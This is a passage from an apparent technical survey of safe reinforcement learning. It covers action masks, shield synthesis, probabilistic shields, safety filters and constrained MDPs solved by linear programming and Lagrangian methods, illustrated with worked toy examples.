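Sayegh and colleagues then used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to estimate how much each input contributed to the agents' decisions. Inputs that determine whether an assignment is valid, such as a server's free capacity, accounted for 0.597 of the total for the penalized agent and 0.519 for the masked one. The estimates varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.056 for the masked agent. As the researchers acknowledge, the result also depends on how they grouped the inputs.

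The behavioural test is more informative. Both agents trained with two to five servers. With the same total capacity spread over more servers, the masked agent accepted slightly more tasks up to six servers, but the penalized agent did better from seven onwards. The penalized agent also held up better when the number of vehicles rose well beyond the training range. These results come from one simulated road, and the study did not test a masked agent with an added validity classifier, which might have combined the strengths of both.

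Another approach is to train the policy itself to avoid invalid actions. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) does this for factories where jobs arrive at random and machines break down. It adds a loss proportional to the total probability the policy gives to invalid actions:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda_{\text{inv}} \sum_{a \text{ invalid in } s} \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

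Over time, the policy should learn to choose valid actions with less help from an external mask. However, this loss deliberately lowers the logits of invalid actions, and the suppression result suggests that, through the shared weights, it can also lower them in unvisited states where the same actions are valid. A separate classifier can learn which actions are valid without directly lowering the policy's logits.

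### Learning a mask from experience

The Craftax classifiers were trained on labels showing whether each action was valid. Often, though, an agent can only find out whether an action is valid by trying it. If a mask learned this way wrongly allows an action, the agent can discover the mistake by trying the action, but if the mask wrongly blocks one, the agent never gets the evidence needed to correct it.

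*Learn What Not to Learn* (2018) removes an action only when the evidence against it is strong. The environment returns a possibly noisy signal between 0 and 1 indicating whether to eliminate an action. The signal's expected value is at most $\ell$ for valid actions and at least $u$ for invalid ones, with $\ell < u$. The program estimates this expected value for each action as a linear function of the state's features, along with a margin of error. It eliminates the action only if the estimate minus this margin exceeds $\ell$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it then never eliminates a valid action. This guarantee requires the expected signal to be linear in the features, and it doesn't cover how soon the program eliminates invalid actions.

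Sometimes the designer knows the rules but the agent can't tell which of them apply. In Sudoku, a number cannot appear twice in a row or column, but an agent that sees the board as an image first has to read the digits. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train a network to read the board while the policy learns to play.

The designer supplies a precondition for every action and a set of constraints on what a board can look like. A program compiles the constraints into a circuit that gives impossible boards, such as one with two numbers in the same cell, a probability of zero. The network takes the image as input and sets the probabilities of the remaining boards. The program then takes the most likely board and masks every action whose precondition that board doesn't meet. The network learns from a single yes-or-no label per step,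 which records whether the step broke a constraint.

Han and colleagues tested the method on 16 tasks involving Sudoku with and without images, graph colouring, and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. On 5-by-5 image Sudoku, 2.5 per cent of episodes contained a violation, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary PPO and 54 per cent for the best competing method, which learns a soft mask. Across all 16 tasks, the new method's violation rate ranged from 0.1 to 6.1 per cent.

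PPO had no access to the rules, so it is a weak comparison. KCAC, an existing method that also uses knowledge of the constraints, is a fairer one, and it violated them in 88 per cent of episodes on the same task. Replacing the circuit with an ordinary neural network made learning highly unstable, which suggests that the constraints contributed much of the benefit.

Knowing the rules also lets the agent learn more from each mistake. After training on a single invalid move, the new method lowered the probability of four related moves, while PPO with a cost for violations lowered the probability of only the move it had seen.

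The mask still depends on how accurately the network recognizes the board. The program gives zero probability to actions that would break the rules on the board as the network recognizes it, so if the real board is different, the agent can still take an illegal action. Violations were more common early in training, before the network had learned to recognize the board.

### How many mistakes does it take to discover a mask?

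Reboul and colleagues study how to discover a mask as a mathematical problem, because checking an action can take more computation than any other step. In civil engineering, for example, an action may change a building's design, and checking whether the new design meets the requirements can take extensive simulation.

In this model, the agent knows $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ for every state and action. An action is valid if its score $\phi(s,a)^\top u^*$ is positive, but the agent does not know the weights $u^*$. The agent observes the exact score after each attempt, whether or not the action was valid, and an invalid attempt ends all reward for the episode.

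Exact scores let the agent work out whether actions it has never tried are valid. Suppose three actions have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the first two score 0.6 and −0.2, the third must score 0.4, so it is valid. After $d$ attempts with independent features, the agent knows the whole mask. An agent that avoids every action it can predict to be invalid therefore makes at most $d$ invalid attempts. Reboul and colleagues argue that penalties use this information poorly because they mix it with the ordinary reward, even though there is never a reason to repeat a known violation.

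They measure performance by regret, the total reward an agent misses over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. If an episode has $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 each, there is a problem on which every algorithm has, for some mask, an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\ d-1\}.$$

The proof uses a row of $d-1$ doors, only one of which is valid. The valid door leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and an invalid one forfeits the whole episode's reward. All invalid doors have the same score, so a failed attempt only rules out the door the agent tried. This argument needs at least two doors, so it covers $d \ge 3$. With 11 doors and 10 steps per episode, an agent tries five invalid doors on average and misses a total reward of 50, while the bound gives 27.5.

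A simple algorithm comes within a constant factor of this limit. Before each episode, it considers every mask consistent with the scores so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. If the policy does as well as it would under that mask, the episode adds no regret. Otherwise, the agent attempts an action whose validity was uncertain and learns more about $u^*$. This can happen at most $d$ times, so the regret is at most $H \min\{T, d\}$, or 120 in the door example.

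### When planning the tests pays off

The lower bound describes the worst case. In other problems, the optimistic algorithm wastes reward because it always tests actions where its optimistic estimates of their reward are highest, even if testing them elsewhere would sacrifice less reward.

Reboul and colleagues show this by changing the doors. One door still leads to a total reward of $H$, but some of the others lead to a corridor that gives a reward of 1 per step. The corridor ends at copies of the same doors, with the same features, so testing a copy reveals whether the original is valid. In a 10-step episode, an agent that takes the corridor collects 8 before it tests a door, so the test loses it only 2 compared with the best possible episode, whereas a wrong door at the start loses it 10.

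The optimistic algorithm never chooses the corridor for this purpose. Any untried door at the start might be worth 10, while the corridor can never pay more than 9. The alternative, which Reboul and colleagues call $\lambda$-planning, works out the cheapest way to make a test. It adds a bonus $\lambda$ for reaching an action of unknown validity and otherwise uses only actions it knows to be valid. It sets the bonus to the lowest value that makes testing worthwhile:

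$$\lambda = \min_\pi \frac{V_{\max} - R_\pi}{p_\pi}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the best return under any mask that is still possible, $R_\pi$ is the expected reward that policy $\pi$ collects before a test, and $p_\pi$ is the probability that it reaches a test. In the corridor example, $\lambda = (10 - 8)/1 = 2$. The regret is at most the sum, over episodes, of $\lambda$ times the number of independent facts about $u^*$ that the agent learns in that episode. A fact learned in the corridor therefore adds 2 to the bound instead of 10.

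If the agent also has to learn the rewards and transitions, the cost of discovering the mask can be added to the cost of learning the rest. For a suitably optimistic algorithm, the extra regret is at most

$$H\left(\min\{T, d\} + \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This requires the learning algorithm's own guarantee to hold while the agent is still discovering the mask, which does not follow from a guarantee for the problem without a mask.

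The model's most restrictive assumption is the exact score. Many environments only show whether an action was valid, which narrows down $u^*$ much less. The agent's mistakes must also be tolerable. Up to $d$ invalid attempts may be acceptable when each one only uses up a simulation run, but not when the mask is meant to keep a walker off a dangerous ledge, since the walker would have to fall to learn it.

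Starting with a similar mask can reduce the number of mistakes. Reboul and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, where the agent started with a mask similar to the one it had to learn. Both algorithms had much lower regret than without this mask, and $\lambda$-planning beat the optimistic algorithm at all but the smallest number of features. Its lead was largest when the two masks were very similar, because the agent then had more valid actions it could use to reach tests that added little regret.

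## Which actions must be masked for safety to last?

When a single mistake could be fatal, the designer has to build the safety mask from a model of where actions lead. The simplest mask blocks every action that could cause a failure at the next step. In the ledge example, only "cross" at Ledge can lead directly to Fall, so this mask allows both actions at Start. A walker who takes the ledge path then has no allowed action at Ledge. The program has to stop there or let the walker cross and risk the fall.

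The mask must therefore block "ledge path" at Start, one step before a fall is possible. In other problems, it must block actions much earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

A closed safe set is a set of non-failure states in each of which some action is certain to keep the system inside the set. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, describe the standard way to find the largest one, which amounts to the following steps:

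1. Begin with all non-failure states.
2. Delete every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

In the ledge example, the set begins as Start, Ledge and Home. Home counts as safe because the walk ends there. The first pass deletes Ledge because crossing might lead to Fall, and keeps Start because the road leads to Home. The second pass deletes nothing, so the closed safe set is Start and Home. "Ledge path" now leads out of the set, so the mask at Start becomes (1, 0, 0). With a finite number of states, the algorithm always finishes because every pass except the last deletes at least one state.

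We can prove by induction that a run starting inside the final set $\Omega$ never fails. Suppose the state at time $t$ is in $\Omega$. Step 2 ensures that at least one action is allowed there, and step 4 ensures that every allowed action leads to a state in $\Omega$, so the state at time $t+1$ is in $\Omega$ too. Since the run starts in $\Omega$, it stays there, and $\Omega$ contains no failure states. The proof holds for any policy that picks only allowed actions, including an untrained network that picks among them at random.

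If the aim is certainty, this mask is also no stricter than necessary. From a deleted state, every action has some chance of leading to a failure or to a state deleted in an earlier pass, so every policy has some chance of failing. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* extends the argument to infinite state spaces. If a fixed policy were certain to stay safe from some state outside the largest closed safe set, all the states from which it was certain to stay safe would form a closed safe set. Adding them to the largest set would produce a larger closed safe set, which is a contradiction.

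Requiring certainty can rule out useful actions. The algorithm checks only whether a failure is possible, so it would block the ledge path even if only one crossing in a million ended in a fall.

### From a written rule to a shield

Designers often start with a rule instead of a list of failure states, and the rule may depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

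Their method, shield synthesis, automatically turns such a rule into a mask. The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine whose current state records as much of the past as the rule requires. For the valve rule, the state records the valve's setting and how recently it changed.

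The designer also supplies a conservative model of the environment, which must include everything the real tank might do but needs no probabilities. The program combines the automaton and the model into a safety game. On each turn, the environment picks the next observation, and then the controller picks an action. The controller wins if play never breaks the rule. Treating the environment as an opponent prepares the shield for the worst flow the model permits. The states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does form a closed safe set, which the program can find by the same kind of deletion.

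For the tank, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and fill the tank. When the level is too low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, enough to last through three seconds of outflow with the valve closed. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model.

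Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. The agent can also give a post-posed shield several actions ranked by preference, and the shield executes the first safe one.

In both cases the shield counts as part of the environment, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges. The agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the environment's state determines the shield's. For example, an agent that saw only the water level couldn't tell whether the valve was free to move. A post-posed shield must also use the same rule for choosing replacement actions throughout training.

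One of their experiments put a robot in a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. The robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or the opponent. The program built the shield in 0.6 seconds. Only agents without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. The only agent to find the best route had a shield, submitted three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield prevented all violations but did not affect performance.

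An agent trained with a shield still needs it after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the game Snake and compared the final policies with the shield removed. In most experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely than agents trained without one, even when the shield gave negative rewards for blocked actions.

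### Allowing a small risk

In many problems every action carries some risk, and the deletion algorithm then removes every state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Let $v(s,a)$ be the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve after taking $a$ in $s$. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, their shield allows $a$ if

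$$\delta\, v(s,a) \le \min_b v(s,b).$$

At $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. It always allows at least one action, so the walker at Ledge can cross. At Start the road has no risk, so the shield blocks the ledge path for any $\delta$ above zero.

This type of shield does not limit total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action or a shortcut that fails 10 per cent of the time. The third stage always carries a 10 per cent risk. The total risk is 10 per cent without shortcuts, 19 per cent with one and 27.1 per cent with both.

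Suppose the designer wants a total risk of at most 0.2. Taking either shortcut alone is acceptable, but taking both is not. Jansen and colleagues' shield uses only the current state, where a shortcut has $v = 0.19$ and the safe action has $v = 0.1$. It allows both shortcuts with $\delta = 0.5$ and blocks both with $\delta = 0.6$. A shield needs a record of the agent's earlier actions to allow one shortcut but not two.

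Even memory doesn't solve the problem completely. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that is certain to fail, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the room the agent enters, so it can't distinguish these policies. Blocking the fatal action in either room interferes with an acceptable policy, while allowing it in both permits the unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues use this case to prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can be guaranteed both to enforce the limit and to avoid interfering with acceptable policies. This conflict disappears at a limit of zero, so a hard mask can do both.

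They settle for "saturated" shields, which enforce the risk limit but would break it if they allowed any other policy. In the coin-toss example, one such shield permits the fatal action only in the first room, and another only in the second. Their online method starts with the strictest shield and, after each episode, allows more of the choices it has seen if the total risk stays within the limit. Updating mid-episode would break the guarantee.

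The table shows results for an agent trained without regard to safety. The first number is the probability of failure, and the second is the share of actions the shield allowed. The fixed-margin shield allows an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by less than a set amount.

| Task | Risk limit | Zero-risk shield | Fixed-margin shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.01 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% |
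| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |

In these three cases, the fixed-margin shield either changed nothing or behaved like the zero-risk shield. The online shield used the whole risk limit in the first two, and it allowed more actions than the zero-risk shield in all three. Its failure probabilities are estimates from simulations.

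### Making the agent divide its risk in advance

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gets a strict guarantee by adding a number to the state, the "safety level", which is the most risk the agent may still take. With each action, the agent also chooses a safety level for every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these levels can't exceed the current level, and no level can be lower than the minimum risk in its state.

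In the three-stage example, the safety level starts at 0.2. If the agent takes the first shortcut, it fails with probability 0.1, so the level $q$ at the second stage must satisfy $0.1 + 0.9q \le 0.2$, which limits $q$ to at most 0.11. The second shortcut carries a risk of 0.19, so the agent may take it only about 12 per cent of the time. If the agent skips the first shortcut, the level stays at 0.2 and the second one is always available. In the coin-toss example, the agent has to divide its risk between the two rooms before the coin lands, so it can't plan to take the fatal action in both.

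Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that depends only on the extended state keeps the total risk within the limit, including during training. The best policy in the extended problem is the best of all policies that respect the limit, provided the program has the exact minimum risks. Their tests included a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states and a risk limit of 1 per cent. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout and earned more reward than two constrained-MDP methods did on every task. They learned more slowly than unshielded agents, especially where the shortest route to the goal was dangerous.

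This guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each exact probability with a range estimated from samples and enforces the limit for the worst values in the range. The shield is safe with high confidence, and returns improve as more samples narrow the ranges. The paper proves that the shield allows every policy that is safe in this worst case. Heck and colleagues' theorem shows that a shield using only the agent's past choices cannot do this, so this one presumably needs extra information, such as safety levels.

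Other methods replace the model with a learned estimate of risk, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of a learned critic, and the paper's theory focuses on deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate whether an option, a course of action lasting several steps, will finish safely. Training on navigation tasks was considerably safer than with a shield that checks one step at a time, and task performance was about the same.

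### Shields for large, changing or partly hidden environments

Computing a shield in advance means analysing every state, which is impractical in large problems. Könighofer and colleagues' online shield runs between the agent's decisions and analyses only the states the agent could soon reach. For each available action, it computes the risk of a violation within the next $k$ steps.

A short horizon brings back the problem of blocking only immediate harm. At Start in the ledge example, a shield with $k = 1$ misses the possible fall on the ledge path, while one with $k = 2$ detects it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between neighbouring decisions, but no fixed $k$ is enough for every problem. The computation time also has no upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait safely until the computation finishes.

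Rules can also change while the agent is running. A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds failure states. Corsi and colleagues compute a separate mask in advance for each obstacle the robot might meet, then combine the relevant masks as the robot moves. Keeping only the actions that every mask allows can leave the robot with none, for example at a junction where one mask allows only "left" and another only "right". The program therefore runs the deletion algorithm again on the combined mask. Corsi and colleagues prove that, for the same model, this produces the same mask as a full recomputation.

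In the experiments, preparation took a few minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than starting from scratch. The shield treats everything the robot can't yet see as unsafe, and it keeps using the old mask until a new one covers the robot's current position.

An agent that can't observe the full state can be certain an action is safe only if it is safe in every state the agent might be in. If "left" is the only safe action in one state and "right" is the only safe action in another that looks the same, no action is certain to be safe, so the agent must avoid getting into that situation. Tracking all the possible states takes a lot of computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces this computation by modelling the safety requirements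 in parts. The shielded agents needed fewer training episodes than unshielded ones and reached higher rewards.

Each of several agents may also have to choose without knowing what the others will do. If two robots meet at a narrow door, either can go through alone, but they collide if both go. Separate masks can guarantee that they don't collide only by making at least one robot wait. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies such shields, and its best combinations of policy and shield reached many targets without a collision.

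### Does a safety filter lower the return?

A safety filter checks each proposed action and overrides it if it could lead out of the closed safe set. Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, in the long run, a perfect filter neither hinders learning nor leaves the agent with a worse policy. Researchers have often assumed that overrides do both. The paper's filter $\phi$ works on the largest closed safe set. It passes every action in the allowed set $A(s)$ unchanged and replaces any other action with an allowed one. The agent trains as if the filter were part of the environment.

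The theorem has three parts:

- Training never leaves the closed safe set, whatever the agent proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place.
- A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, if it runs through the same filter.

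The first part is the induction proof again, and the second resembles Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence argument. The third follows from comparing the best values in the two problems. For any estimate $V$ of the value of later states,

$$\max_{a \in A}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big] = \max_{b \in A(s)}\Big[r(s,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the allowed actions. The optimal values in the two problems therefore satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution.

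The result depends on these assumptions:

- The filter is perfect in the sense above and doesn't change over time.
- Every training episode starts inside the largest closed safe set, which isn't empty.
- The environment's transition probabilities and rewards don't change, and the rewards are bounded and discounted.
- The algorithm's own conditions for convergence, such as trying actions often enough, still hold with the filter running.

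The theorem also requires technical conditions for continuous states and actions. It doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns, and it assumes a convergence guarantee that deep networks usually lack.

The paper's claim to overturn the belief that safety inevitably limits performance holds only in comparison with the best policy that never risks a failure. The filtered walker in the ledge example can learn to get the best safe return, 1, but not the 2.7 that the ledge path averages.

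Oh and colleagues tested filters in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, a small car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

A perfect filter would have been impractical to compute, because the car has 72 observed variables in one task and 40 in the other. The researchers instead trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe, along with a value function that estimates whether a state is safe. The value-based filter uses that estimate directly. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation, since a stationary car can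 stay safe indefinitely.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task with any seed. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than the two comparison methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method for constrained MDPs, had the most violations on Goal, while plain SAC had the most on Circle. Both filters matched or beat the comparison methods' returns. The rollout-based filter had clearly the highest return on Circle, probably because it kept the car from wasting time on attempts that ended at the wall.

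These counts cover only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as any task policy, although it can be reused for other tasks with the same dangers. The count of zero also depends on accurate simulation, which is harder to achieve for a real robot. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best returns and fewest violations.

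The rollout-based filter isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it can reject a safe action if the fallback policy fails to stop the car in time. A filter that is stricter than necessary still prevents every failure if it keeps the system inside some closed safe set, because the induction proof works for any such set. The guarantee on returns is weaker, since the agent can match only the best policy the filter allows. If the ledge example had a second safe road worth 2 and the filter blocked it, the walker could get at most 1.

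Conservative models often cause this kind of loss. If the inflow to the water tank never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it above 93 litres. Corsi and colleagues' method divides a continuous space into a grid, and the mask allows an action in a cell only if it is safe at every point in that cell. A finer grid allows more actions but takes longer to compute.

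## What does a constrained MDP promise?

The risk limits in the previous section restrict the probability of failure. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) extends the idea to any quantity a designer can count, such as fuel, wear or collisions. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to each step, separate from the reward, and sets a budget $d$ for the expected total. The agent's task is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

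In the ledge example, if a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of falling. A walker who takes the ledge path with probability $p$ has an expected return of $(1-p) + 2.7p = 1 + 1.7p$ and an expected cost of $0.1p$. With a budget of 0.05, $p$ can be at most 0.5, so the best policy takes the ledge path from Start with probability 0.5 and has an expected return of 1.85.

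That policy meets the constraint even though one walk in twenty ends in a fall. Each walk has a cost of either 0 or 1, so 0.05 is only the average. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* objects to CMDPs because they can permit rare catastrophic failures on individual runs in this way. The average can also hide how unevenly the cost is spread across runs. A policy with a cost of 25 on every run meets a budget of 25, and so does one with a cost of 1,000 on one run in forty and 0 on the rest.

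### Solving for frequencies

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve a finite CMDP with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the classic treatment of CMDPs, and the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives short proofs of the book's main results.

The variables are not the policy's probabilities, because probabilities from successive steps multiply, which makes the return non-linear. Instead, $x(s,a)$ stands for the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The programme is

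$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The first constraint is bookkeeping: the agent acts in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. The second is the budget.

The ledge example has three variables. The bookkeeping gives $x_{\text{road}} + x_{\text{ledge}} = 1$ at Start and $x_{\text{cross}} = x_{\text{ledge}}$ at Ledge. The objective is $x_{\text{road}} + 2.7\,x_{\text{cross}}$, and the budget requires $0.1\,x_{\text{cross}} \le 0.05$. At the optimum all three variables equal 0.5. (The example has no discounting, but *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* proves that linear programming also gives the constrained optimum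 for undiscounted totals.)

To get a policy from the solution, the program divides each frequency by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

This formula also shows why the agent needs no memory. Any policy, even one that uses the whole history, produces a set of frequencies. The formula turns them into a memoryless policy with the same frequencies, and therefore the same return and cost.

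In a constrained MDP, unlike an ordinary one, the right choice in one state can depend on how often runs start in another. If half of all walks began at Home, walkers at Start could take the ledge path every time, because the overall probability of a fall would still be $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$.

### Why the best policy may have to randomize

A deterministic walker has only two options at Start. Always taking the ledge path has a cost of 0.1, which exceeds the budget. The best deterministic policy therefore takes the road and earns 1 instead of 1.85.

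An optimal policy needs little randomness. A linear programme has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints. Without a budget there is one constraint per state, which leaves one action for each state the agent visits. Each budget adds a constraint and so allows one more action. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* gives the same limit for discounted problems, with randomization adding at most $M$ actions in total when there are $M$ constraints. With a single budget, the agent therefore has to randomize in at most one state, between two actions.

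Suppose a delivery van can make three optional detours. The first earns 7 and uses 6 litres of fuel, and the other two each earn 5 and use 5 litres. With a budget of 10 litres, the best fixed plan makes the two 5-litre detours and earns 10. A randomizing policy always makes the first detour, which earns the most per litre, and adds one of the others on 80 per cent of trips. On average it uses 10 litres and earns 11. But the trips with two detours use 11 litres, so a van with a 10-litre tank would run out of fuel.

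Designers often want a deterministic policy for reasons like this, or because a random choice is hard to justify to the person it affects. But the best deterministic policy is much harder to find than the best randomized one. Choosing a fixed set of detours is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. The randomizing van avoids this difficulty because it can use the rest of its budget by taking one more detour with some probability.

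With two constraints, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any deterministic policy satisfies both. The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses an agent that travels between $N$ cities and gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home city, with a discount factor of 1/2. If it returns home every $m$ steps, its discounted total is $1/(1 - 2^{-m})$. The two constraints require this total to be at least and at most its value for $m = N$, so a deterministic agent that satisfies both must come home after exactly $N$ steps. It can't visit another city twice on the way, because it would then repeat that loop forever. Its route is therefore a round trip through every city, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

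Approximation is easier when there is only one constraint. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that comes as close to the best deterministic return as the designer wants. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

In many physical systems, the policy doesn't need to flip a coin, because noise in the state can supply the randomness. If walkers set out from random points along a line, those in the left half could take the ledge path and those in the right half the road. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding et al., 2024) uses the general version of this result, that deterministic policies are enough if no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state.

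### Putting a price on a fall

Most learning methods move the constraint into the objective. The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost, and the combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

For the ledge example this becomes

$$L(p,\lambda) = 1 + 1.7p - \lambda(0.1p - 0.05) = 1 + 0.05\lambda + (1.7 - 0.1\lambda)\,p.$$

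If $\lambda$ is below 17, the walker does best with $p = 1$, and if it is above 17, with $p = 0$. At exactly 17, the two paths are equally good and every $p$ gives 1.85, the constrained optimum. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with the budget. Up to $d = 0.1$, the best return is $1 + 17d$, so raising the budget by 0.01 adds 0.17 to it.

Even a designer who knew the right penalty could not reliably obtain $p = 0.5$ by subtracting 17 for each fall and solving an ordinary MDP. The solver may return any policy that is optimal at that penalty, including $p = 1$, which uses twice the budget. No fixed penalty makes $p = 0.5$ the only optimal choice. At 16 the walker always takes the ledge path, and at 18 it never does.

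*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1 it incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn reward.

### Learning the price during training

Primal-dual methods adjust the multiplier while the policy learns. After each batch of experience, the program sets

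$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. The policy then learns from the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this requires relatively small changes to the code of PPO or SAC. The PPO version, PPO-Lagrangian, is a common baseline.

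Suppose the walker fully adapts to each new multiplier and $\alpha$ is 100. The multiplier starts at 0, so the walker always takes the ledge path and is over budget by 0.05. The multiplier rises to 5, 10, 15 and then 20, where the walker switches to the road. The walker is now under budget by 0.05, so the multiplier drops to 15 and the walker switches back to the ledge. The multiplier then alternates between 20 and 15 forever, and the walker keeps switching paths. Averaged over the updates, $p$ settles at 0.5, but no single policy has that value, and half of the policies have a cost of twice the budget. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 17, but the walker still switches.

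*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) states that the existing convergence proofs rely on updating the Lagrange multiplier more slowly than the policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that this order "just cannot work" and that the multiplier should update faster. In its simulation of one state with two actions, only the slower variable converged.

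The ledge example supports the objection for the plain Lagrangian. With an entropy bonus, however, the walker's best $p$ falls smoothly as the multiplier rises. It reaches 0.5 when the multiplier is 17, and a slowly changing multiplier can settle there. Rozada and colleagues add a different smoothing term and prove that the current policy, not just the average of past policies, converges to the optimum of the smoothed problem. That optimum can differ slightly from the original problem's.

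Even a valid convergence proof applies only to the end result of training. Before then, policies can violate the constraint until the Lagrange multiplier rises enough to enforce it.

### Damping the oscillation

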